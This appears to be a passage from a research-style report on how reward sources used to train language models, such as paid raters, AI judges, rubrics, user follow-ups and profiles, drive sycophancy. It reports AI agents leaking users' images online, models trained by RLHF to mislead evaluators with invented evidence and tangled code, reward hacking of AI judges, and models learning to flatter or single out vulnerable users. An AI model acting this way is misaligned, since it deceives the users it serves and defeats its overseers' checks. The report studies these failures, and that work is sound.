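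The clearest example of harm from stored content came later that month. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that agents had sent data out of the company's internal training and testing systems, and that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying of the incident, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

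The links were unlisted, and the hosting sites had removed most of the images by the time of the reports. Before training on user data, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers, but a photograph can identify someone without any of these. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The company also said that it cannot link the images to accounts, so it presumably cannot warn the people who uploaded them.

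The leak happened because OpenAI kept users' images where agents with internet access could reach them. It did not depend on anyone's approval of a reply, so the same thing could happen at a company whose chatbot has no thumbs buttons. Conversely, a company could remove every name and photograph from its chats, store them securely and delete them after training, and still teach a model to flatter, because none of these precautions changes the ratings used in training.

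Protecting users' privacy can conflict with reducing sycophancy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. Some of the conversations contain sensitive details, and most users probably don't realise that strangers may read them. But the contractors can judge a reply more independently than the user it may have flattered. If OpenAI stopped showing them users' chats, it would have to use invented conversations or automatic checks, or rely more on what users liked.

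## Users' requests scored by paid raters

Before OpenAI used contractors to rate real ChatGPT conversations, it used a similar method to build InstructGPT, a model that shortly preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its customers' requests into practice tasks and paid other people to judge the answers.

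### InstructGPT's prompts and raters

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. Customers repeatedly saw a notice there that the company could train on what they typed. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. Contractors wrote more prompts because customers rarely sent the older GPT-3 models the plain instructions that OpenAI needed to get started.

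| Stage of training | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Example answers by contractors |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Contractors' rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The reward model's scores |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose them with a test of how well they handled sensitive text and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' rankings. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

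For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons between pairs, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The researchers then adjusted the reward model to minimise the average of

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where r is again the reward model's score. The quantity is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, so training pushes the scores into the contractors' order. In the last stage, the language model received a random customer prompt and wrote one answer, the reward model scored it, and the exercise ended there. Nothing the customer did later could change the score.

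The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on paid raters' preferences can therefore make a model more accurate, even though OpenAI told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness when labelling the training data.

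The contractors' judgements also affected InstructGPT's answers in ways that no customer had asked for. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

### AI judges, written criteria and automatic checks

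Since then, researchers have found ways to do much of the scoring without people. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, kept human judgements for helpfulness but used a model to judge harmlessness against a list of written principles. More recent methods write separate criteria for each request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early example, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they work. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets it, and a program combines the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.

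Suppose a user asks for a job application letter that mentions a degree they never finished. The rubric might give 5 points for addressing the job advert and 3 for staying under a page, and deduct 6 for claiming the degree. The score is the total divided by the 8 available points, so an honest letter that meets both positive criteria scores 1, and a letter that also meets both but includes the false claim scores 0.25. The user might well prefer the second letter, but that preference doesn't affect the reward.

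Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rewards based on such checks have been very successful in mathematics and programming, and gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method needs a correct answer to check against, which many requests don't have. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification tasks or questions.

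Developers can combine these methods. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Developers also still use paid raters, as Anthropic's September 2026 system card and OpenAI's recent hiring show.

### Why an unseen rater is harder to manipulate

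Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because a model normally knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on average across all the raters, not ones that play on a particular rater's loneliness or politics.

Suppose that people ask a chatbot whether they should quit their jobs to trade shares. A tenth of them are desperate for encouragement and say so in their first message. They approve 90% of encouraging replies, while everyone else approves only 10%. Both groups approve half of all cautious replies. (These figures are invented.)

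If users rate the replies to their own requests, the model gets the most reward by encouraging the desperate tenth of them and cautioning everyone else. Its average approval is then 54%, compared with 50% if it cautions everybody. If strangers with the same mix of tastes do the rating instead, a random rater approves an encouraging reply to a desperate user only 18% of the time, while a cautious reply still gets 50%. Training then favours caution for everyone. The user's message still reveals the weakness, but exploiting it no longer raises the model's reward.

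Separation also removes the reward for changing users. Converting Bob paid off only because Bob supplied the later ratings.

However, this argument has a gap, because raters may try to judge as the user would. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the customer wanted. A rater who reads "I've worked on this poem for a year" may reward praise out of sympathy for the poet, and the model can then learn to praise people who say such things. The reward in this case reflects the rater's guess at the user's reaction rather than the reaction itself. The effect is probably weaker than with direct user approval, since a rater with no stake in the poem can more easily see that it is bad.

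Hundreds of human raters have different quirks that partly cancel out, but a single AI judge may score every answer in a training run. The model can then be rewarded each time it exploits the same flaw in that judge's scoring. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge affected the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same. A model can exploit an AI judge without manipulating a person, but the habits it learns can still mislead people later.

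### When the rater is also the user

Paid raters sometimes take part in the conversations they score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's early assistant. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Williams and colleagues call this arrangement the main exception to their argument, because the conversation can reveal things about the person scoring it.

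Anthropic instructed workers in writing to ask themselves whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to "directly help me". It added that if a worker described a difficult personal situation, helping might involve empathy. Workers were therefore judging replies to their own messages, which may sometimes have been about their own lives.

The group of workers was also small. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic later relied on around 30 regular workers for its high-priority tasks. The helpfulness data came to about 118,000 choices, so the busiest workers probably made thousands each. In the final phase, of about five weeks, Anthropic retrained the models roughly weekly on new choices and gave the updated models back to the workers. A model could in principle have learned to recognise a regular worker's interests or style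 and adapt to them, but this set-up is not evidence that any model did.

These workers still differed from ordinary users. Anthropic paid them, told them that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them about invented facts and websites. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, though, and the workers often preferred replies that contained dead links. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. Payment and instructions can make raters more careful, but they don't make a rater who is also the user as independent as someone outside the conversation.

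### Raters' taste for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) later used Anthropic's data to study sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness set on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which reply the worker had chosen. It was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

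Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of the workers' choices. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful replies. They were rating replies to their own messages, so the result shows that people like a chatbot to agree with them. It is weaker evidence about raters who read someone else's conversation.

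Another experiment in the same paper tested such raters directly. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. For each one, five crowdworkers compared a reply that corrected the user with one that convincingly agreed. None of the workers was the user who held the belief, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false.

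The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar problem. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a detailed correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, though a reader might reasonably mark down a correction that explains nothing.

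Sharma and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by telling a model to deceive people, generating 4,096 replies for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary chatbot replies would rarely be so persuasive. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring replies, so the test is a reasonable warning of what that search might find.

Training on the raters' preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards work that users said they liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers generated up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. Sycophancy was also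 present before reinforcement learning began, so the raters' preferences can't be its only source.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) supports that caution. It measured 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Versions that had only been through pretraining rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did so to some extent. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that raters caused the behaviour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that research in this field does not test how people perceive the replies it labels sycophantic.

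### Answers that convince without being correct

Agreeing with raters is only one way to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also teaches models to make wrong answers look right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

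For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated human checking. In a pilot, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another's.

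The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
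|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Arena votes. The paper treats the case as a jump to a persuasive style favoured by a flawed reward. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise reflects more convincing errors, not a different mix of questions.

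The trained reading models gave more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence. One evaluator cited the economic figures in a made-up passage as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

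The model had no information about any of these evaluators. The people whose judgements trained the reward models for the reading task were not the people it later misled, and Arena voters had been judging answers to their own questions. The same methods evidently worked on different groups. The programming result also shows that an automatic check that tests too little can have the same fault as a hurried rater.

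When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for true correctness, they became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when wrong. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Longer time limits or better tools might have helped the evaluators, but commercial raters also work to deadlines. The experiments also used small models, although newer models write better arguments.

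### Weaknesses that raters share

The InstructGPT results also suggest that raters have much in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the remaining group. Most of what a reward model learns therefore carries over to new people. OpenAI wanted this because it makes the model useful to people outside the group, but it also means that a trick that works on some raters will probably work on other raters and on users.

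In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, training produced a model that singled out vulnerable people. Keeping users out of the scoring can stop training from rewarding this behavior. Training can still reward answers that exploit a weakness most people share, such as trust in confident statistics, so the model might mislead all users in the same way.

Hiring more raters helps if their mistakes are independent, because a majority vote cancels many of them, but it helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, and that the usual check of whether raters agree with each other does not remove this bias. For example, raters who all have three minutes to judge a long argument may agree on the wrong answer. More time, access to sources and subject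 knowledge address that problem more directly than hiring more raters does.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic, while keeping it as close as possible to the model ordinary training would produce. The penalty could offset raters' preference for agreement even if every rater shares it. It would not reduce the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' reading task, because the user there had expressed no belief for the model to agree with.

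## Learning from what users write next

Keeping users out of the scoring makes them harder to target, but it also discards information that only they have. A paid rater can't tell that a program crashed on the user's computer, or that the user wanted a shorter letter. Users often mention such things in their next message, so researchers have looked for ways to train on follow-up messages without asking anyone for a rating.

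Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. People shared their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages into five types.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
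|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% | A request for a 2,000-word essay |
| New request | 40.40% | A question about something else |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | "i said 2000 + word" |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | "give me 20 more", for the second time |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Re-attempts with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to 1, partly because satisfied users often just leave. These re-attempts make up 83% of what users write after the fifth turn of a conversation. But the category is broad. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood signifies in an invented world, then asked how different social classes there would see it. That user may have been happy with the first answer.

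### Rewriting and ranking replies

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They applied it in two ways to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

The rewriting method starts from a reply that drew feedback. The researchers show the model its reply and the user's next message, and ask for a revision. The revision and the original then form a pair, with the revision marked as better. The researchers train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases the average of

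log σ(β[log(new(y⁺)/old(y⁺)) − log(new(y⁻)/old(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the revision, y⁻ is the original reply, and "new" and "old" are the probabilities under the trained model and the starting model. Training therefore makes the revision more likely relative to the original. The model doesn't see the complaint during this step, so it learns to give the revised answer straight away.

The model sees a profile of the user, which the researchers create by giving a model the user's past messages and asking for up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. A reward model also reads the profile and scores both the original reply and the revision suggested by the user's message. The researchers drop the pair if the revision scores lower, so a prediction of the user's taste determines whether the suggested change enters training.

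The ranking method covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each request, the reward model scores them using the profile, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The user never reacts to any of these answers, so the reward is a guess at the user's approval.

To measure success, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model compare the new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. They gave it the user's profile and asked it to judge as that user would. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following that isn't tailored to individual users.

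| Training method | Wins against ChatGPT's replies, judged as the user | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewriting without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewriting with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Ranking without a profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Ranking with a profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Feedback and profiles raised scores by 3 to 6 points when the judge imitated the user, but by less than 1 point on the general test, so they mainly helped the model fit the individual user. Ten human participants also preferred the trained models to the starting model, 72.6% of the time for rewriting and 74.0% for ranking.

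The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. Some of the noise probably came from the researchers' set-up. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. Someone who complained that ChatGPT's essay was too short may therefore appear to be complaining about a Llama essay of a different length.

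In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematical solutions with comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never supplied the correct answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated complaints were based on errors that human annotators had already marked, whereas complaints in real chat logs may be wrong.

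### Learning from hindsight

Self-distillation needs neither rewritten replies nor a reward model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) run the same model twice on the same conversation. The second time, they add the user's follow-up to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message the model should use to guide its answer. The model with this hint is the teacher for the model without it.

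The teacher doesn't write anything. It only assigns a new probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply that the user has already received. The training signal for each token is

log p(token | history, follow-up) − log p(token | history),

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

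In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% before the complaint was added to the context and 3% afterward, its signal would be log(0.03/0.60), or −3.0, so training would discourage it. If "YES" had a probability of 70% both times, its signal would be zero. Training can therefore correct the format without changing the answer, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole reply. When a follow-up is unrelated to the reply, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after an email draft, the signal is close to zero throughout the reply.

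Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. The conversations contained about 50,000 pairs of a reply and the user's follow-up. The data was off-policy because the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the current version of the model being trained.

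| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (obeying precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

Only the smaller model's score on the mathematics and coding benchmark clearly fell. The researchers think weaker models interpret follow-ups less reliably. The larger model's score on that benchmark also fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4, when they trained it on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selection.

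Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the text of the same replies lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, because the replies often came from weaker models. Self-distillation on the same conversations raised the score because the users' messages helped identify which parts of those replies to unlearn.

### Complaints that inform and complaints that only disapprove

A tenant asks whether the landlord may keep part of the deposit for a stained carpet, and the model correctly says yes. The tenant could reply, "You misread clause 4, it excludes carpets," which anyone with the contract can check. The tenant could also reply, "You're supposed to be on my side," which gives no information about the deposit, only about what the tenant disliked. Both messages would probably count as re-attempts with feedback, and a compliant model could respond to either by taking the tenant's side.

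Jin and colleagues' rewriting prompt doesn't separate the two. It instructs the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but it doesn't instruct the model to check whether the user is right. The filter might catch a bad revision, but the reward model scores replies using the tenant's profile, so the concession may also score highly if the tenant likes support.

Self-distillation has a similar weakness, since its teacher is an ordinary language model with a complaint in its context. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how a chemistry model responded when told its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. A teacher that behaved this way would lower the probability of many correct answers after an unjustified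 complaint. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models handle such challenges better when they can reason before answering. The self-distillation teacher cannot do this because it only rescores an existing reply.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested how much of the benefit comes from the information in a complaint. They planted errors in good replies and asked models to improve the replies with different amounts of help.

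| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "There is a problem" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Disapproval alone gave about a third of the full benefit. But every reply in this test contained a real error. When a user objects to an accurate reply, disapproval can only make the reply worse or leave it unchanged.

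Even a justified follow-up may be the wrong thing to train on. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the first recipe was not a mistake, and a model trained to give the revised answer first would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which real feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. The rest is useful mainly for personalization. In matters of taste, a user's displeasure is informative in itself, because users know their own preferences best. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses a teacher that has seen the shopper's next message, which might say that the shoes should be cheaper.

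One system, described in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sorts follow-ups before training on them. A judge model extracts an evaluative signal, which is a score of +1, −1 or 0, and a directive signal, which is a hint about what to change. "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" also yields a hint. This distinction only roughly matches the one between approval and information. A passing software test yields only a score, yet it is good evidence that the code works. "Stop criticising my plan" yields a clear hint but contains no evidence about the plan. To separate information from approval, the judge model would also have to classify messages by whether someone other than the user could check them.

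Real users sometimes reward undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the winning answer was the more validating one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less validating one. Across all claims the gap was only 8.6 points, and much of that came from cases where the user was right. Users therefore seem to reward undeserved agreement mainly in conversations about people's conduct and relationships, where nobody can test whether a claim is right.

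### Is the signal too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues found that praise can be a poor guide to quality. In logs from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get past a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to perform harmful tasks. A company that rewarded every praised reply in training would also reward replies to those prompts.

The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o mini answer users' requests again, either from scratch or after seeing the original reply and the complaint, and fine-tuned older open models on the results. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when trained on the answers written with the complaints, and 6.38 when trained on those written from scratch. But on WildBench, which has longer and more precise requests,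 the model trained with complaints scored 23.4, below both the version trained on from-scratch answers (28.0) and the model before fine-tuning (26.0). Liu and colleagues suggest as one explanation that learning to infer unspoken wishes makes a model worse at following clear instructions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They looked at real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the user's problem. A strong AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, and 54% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. It often favoured changes of style over the correction. If AI judges overlook what users notice, replacing users with AI judges makes the evaluation less accurate as well as more independent. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because human annotators agreed only slightly with the automatic test of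 whether a real problem had been fixed. The researchers also revised replies without training on them, so Liu and colleagues' training results are still a warning.

### The user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a proposition that connects self-distillation to user approval. They assume that the user has a hidden reward r, and tends to write follow-ups that score well on it. After a history x and reply y, the user writes follow-up o with probability

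p(o|x,y) = p(o|x) × exp(r(x,y,o)) / Z(x,y),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that the teacher updates by Bayes' rule, so that a reply becomes more probable if it would have made the observed follow-up more likely. Averaged over follow-ups, the signal for a whole reply is then

r(x,y) − log Z(x,y).

The researchers interpret this as self-distillation implicitly maximizing the user's hidden reward. That reward covers whatever drives the user's next message, which may include a desire for praise as well as accuracy. If this interpretation is right and users enjoy flattery, self-distillation will teach a model to flatter them, even if nobody has rated a response or trained a reward model.

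The second term complicates this, because Z also depends on the reply. Suppose a reply is worth 5 to the user whatever they write next. Then r and log Z are both 5, and the signal is zero, however pleased the user is. In general, the average signal measures how much the user's reactions to a reply differ from their reactions across all replies.

The earlier business-plan figures show the effect. Suppose users write "thanks" after 30% of flattering replies and 10% of honest ones, and something neutral otherwise. If the model flatters 20% of the time, the average signal is 0.085 for flattery and 0.007 for honesty, so training favours flattery. If it flatters 80% of the time, the average signal is 0.004 for flattery and 0.081 for honesty, so training favours honesty. Under these assumptions, unlike repeated filtering by approval, the method would not drive flattery to 100%.

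Real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so this offers little protection. The prompt asks the teacher to use the follow-up as guidance, and it may simply do what the user seems to want. Kleine Buening and colleagues list positive reactions among the follow-ups that produce strong signals. They also warn that users' messages may encourage evasive or misleading replies, and that the method cannot by itself separate benign signals from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt, which would make the user's message one consideration among several.

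### What a profile adds

RLHI removes the protection of having a rater the model can't see, because the model and the reward model are given the same profile. In the earlier share-trading example, a reward model given the profile "wants encouragement, dislikes warnings" could predict a desperate user's own approval instead of a stranger's. The model would again be rewarded for encouraging such users, even if they never mentioned their state of mind in that conversation. Williams and colleagues suggest that almost any consistent difference in users' backgrounds is enough for a model to learn to distinguish the susceptible ones.

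Most of the preferences that Jin and colleagues report are harmless matters of style, such as structured answers or a serious tone. A model can do less damage with "prefers numbered lists" than with "recently divorced and wants reassurance". But their prompt is about how the user likes the assistant to respond, and for some people an accurate answer would be that they want reassurance.

User profiles often increase sycophancy even when models aren't trained on them, but the effect is avoidable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park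 and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles made from these conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not significantly change GPT 5.1's.

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Kleine Buening and colleagues report testing whether their training increases sycophancy. Self-distillation left Qwen3-8B's TruthfulQA score unchanged at about 36%, but that benchmark tests for common misconceptions, not for giving in to a user. The two papers' other measures could hide an increase in sycophancy. Jin and colleagues' judge imitates the user, so flattery the user would enjoy counts as a success. In the personalization experiments with self-distillation, the judge was told to ignore factual correctness.

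Those experiments show that the direction of training depends on the user. One simulated user disliked opening praise such as "Good question", and self-distillation taught the model to leave it out. Another wanted short, casual answers, and after only 50 interactions the trained model beat the original 85% of the time. The model might learn just as quickly to praise a user who wanted praise.

In the nearest thing to a direct test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness, and compared it with models trained to favour the opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher on average, and 6 points higher for supportiveness. Because they had picked values likely to cause trouble, the result shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how often it occurs. A profile that includes a preference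 for support could plausibly have the same effect on a reward model.

Researchers can also use a model as its own teacher to reduce sycophancy. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) rewards answers that stay the same whether or not the prompt hints at what the user believes. This cut the rate of sycophantic answers from between 10.9% and 18.1% to between 6.7% and 8.6%. Consistency training moves a model towards the answer it would have given without knowing the user's opinion. Self-distillation from follow-ups instead uses the user's reaction, moving the model towards what it would have answered had it known that reaction in advance.

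Jin and colleagues, like Kleine Buening and colleagues, trained models on messages from WildChat users who had never talked to those models, so the models could not have influenced the feedback. That would change if a company trained continuously on its own users' conversations, as Wang and colleagues' system can and as Jin and colleagues recommend. The current model would then have already influenced the people who write the follow-ups and the messages used to build each new profile. A model that had accustomed someone to praise could later receive a profile that lists a preference for more of it.

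## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on the approval of its users. It decided to release the model partly because a sample of users liked it. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

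Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More seriously, OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

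Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a longer one on 2 May.

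### How a reward loses influence

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to a model separately and then combine them in one update. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not disclosed what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

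The simplest way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Suppose the primary signal has 80% of the weight and scores an honest reply half a point above a flattering one, while the remaining signals score the two equally. The honest reply then leads by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 points. If engineers move 10 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to thumbs ratings, on which the flattering reply scores one point higher, the lead falls to 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. Of the 0.15-point loss, 0.10 comes from users' preference for flattery and 0.05 from the smaller weight on the primary signal.

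With the penalised training described earlier, a lead of L points for honesty multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−L/β). Say that the model flatters 20% of the time before training, that β is 0.1, and that the memory and fresher-data changes each cost honesty another 0.15 points. (All these figures are invented.)

| Changes included in the update | Honest reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
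|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 2% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 8% |
| All three | −0.05 | 29% |

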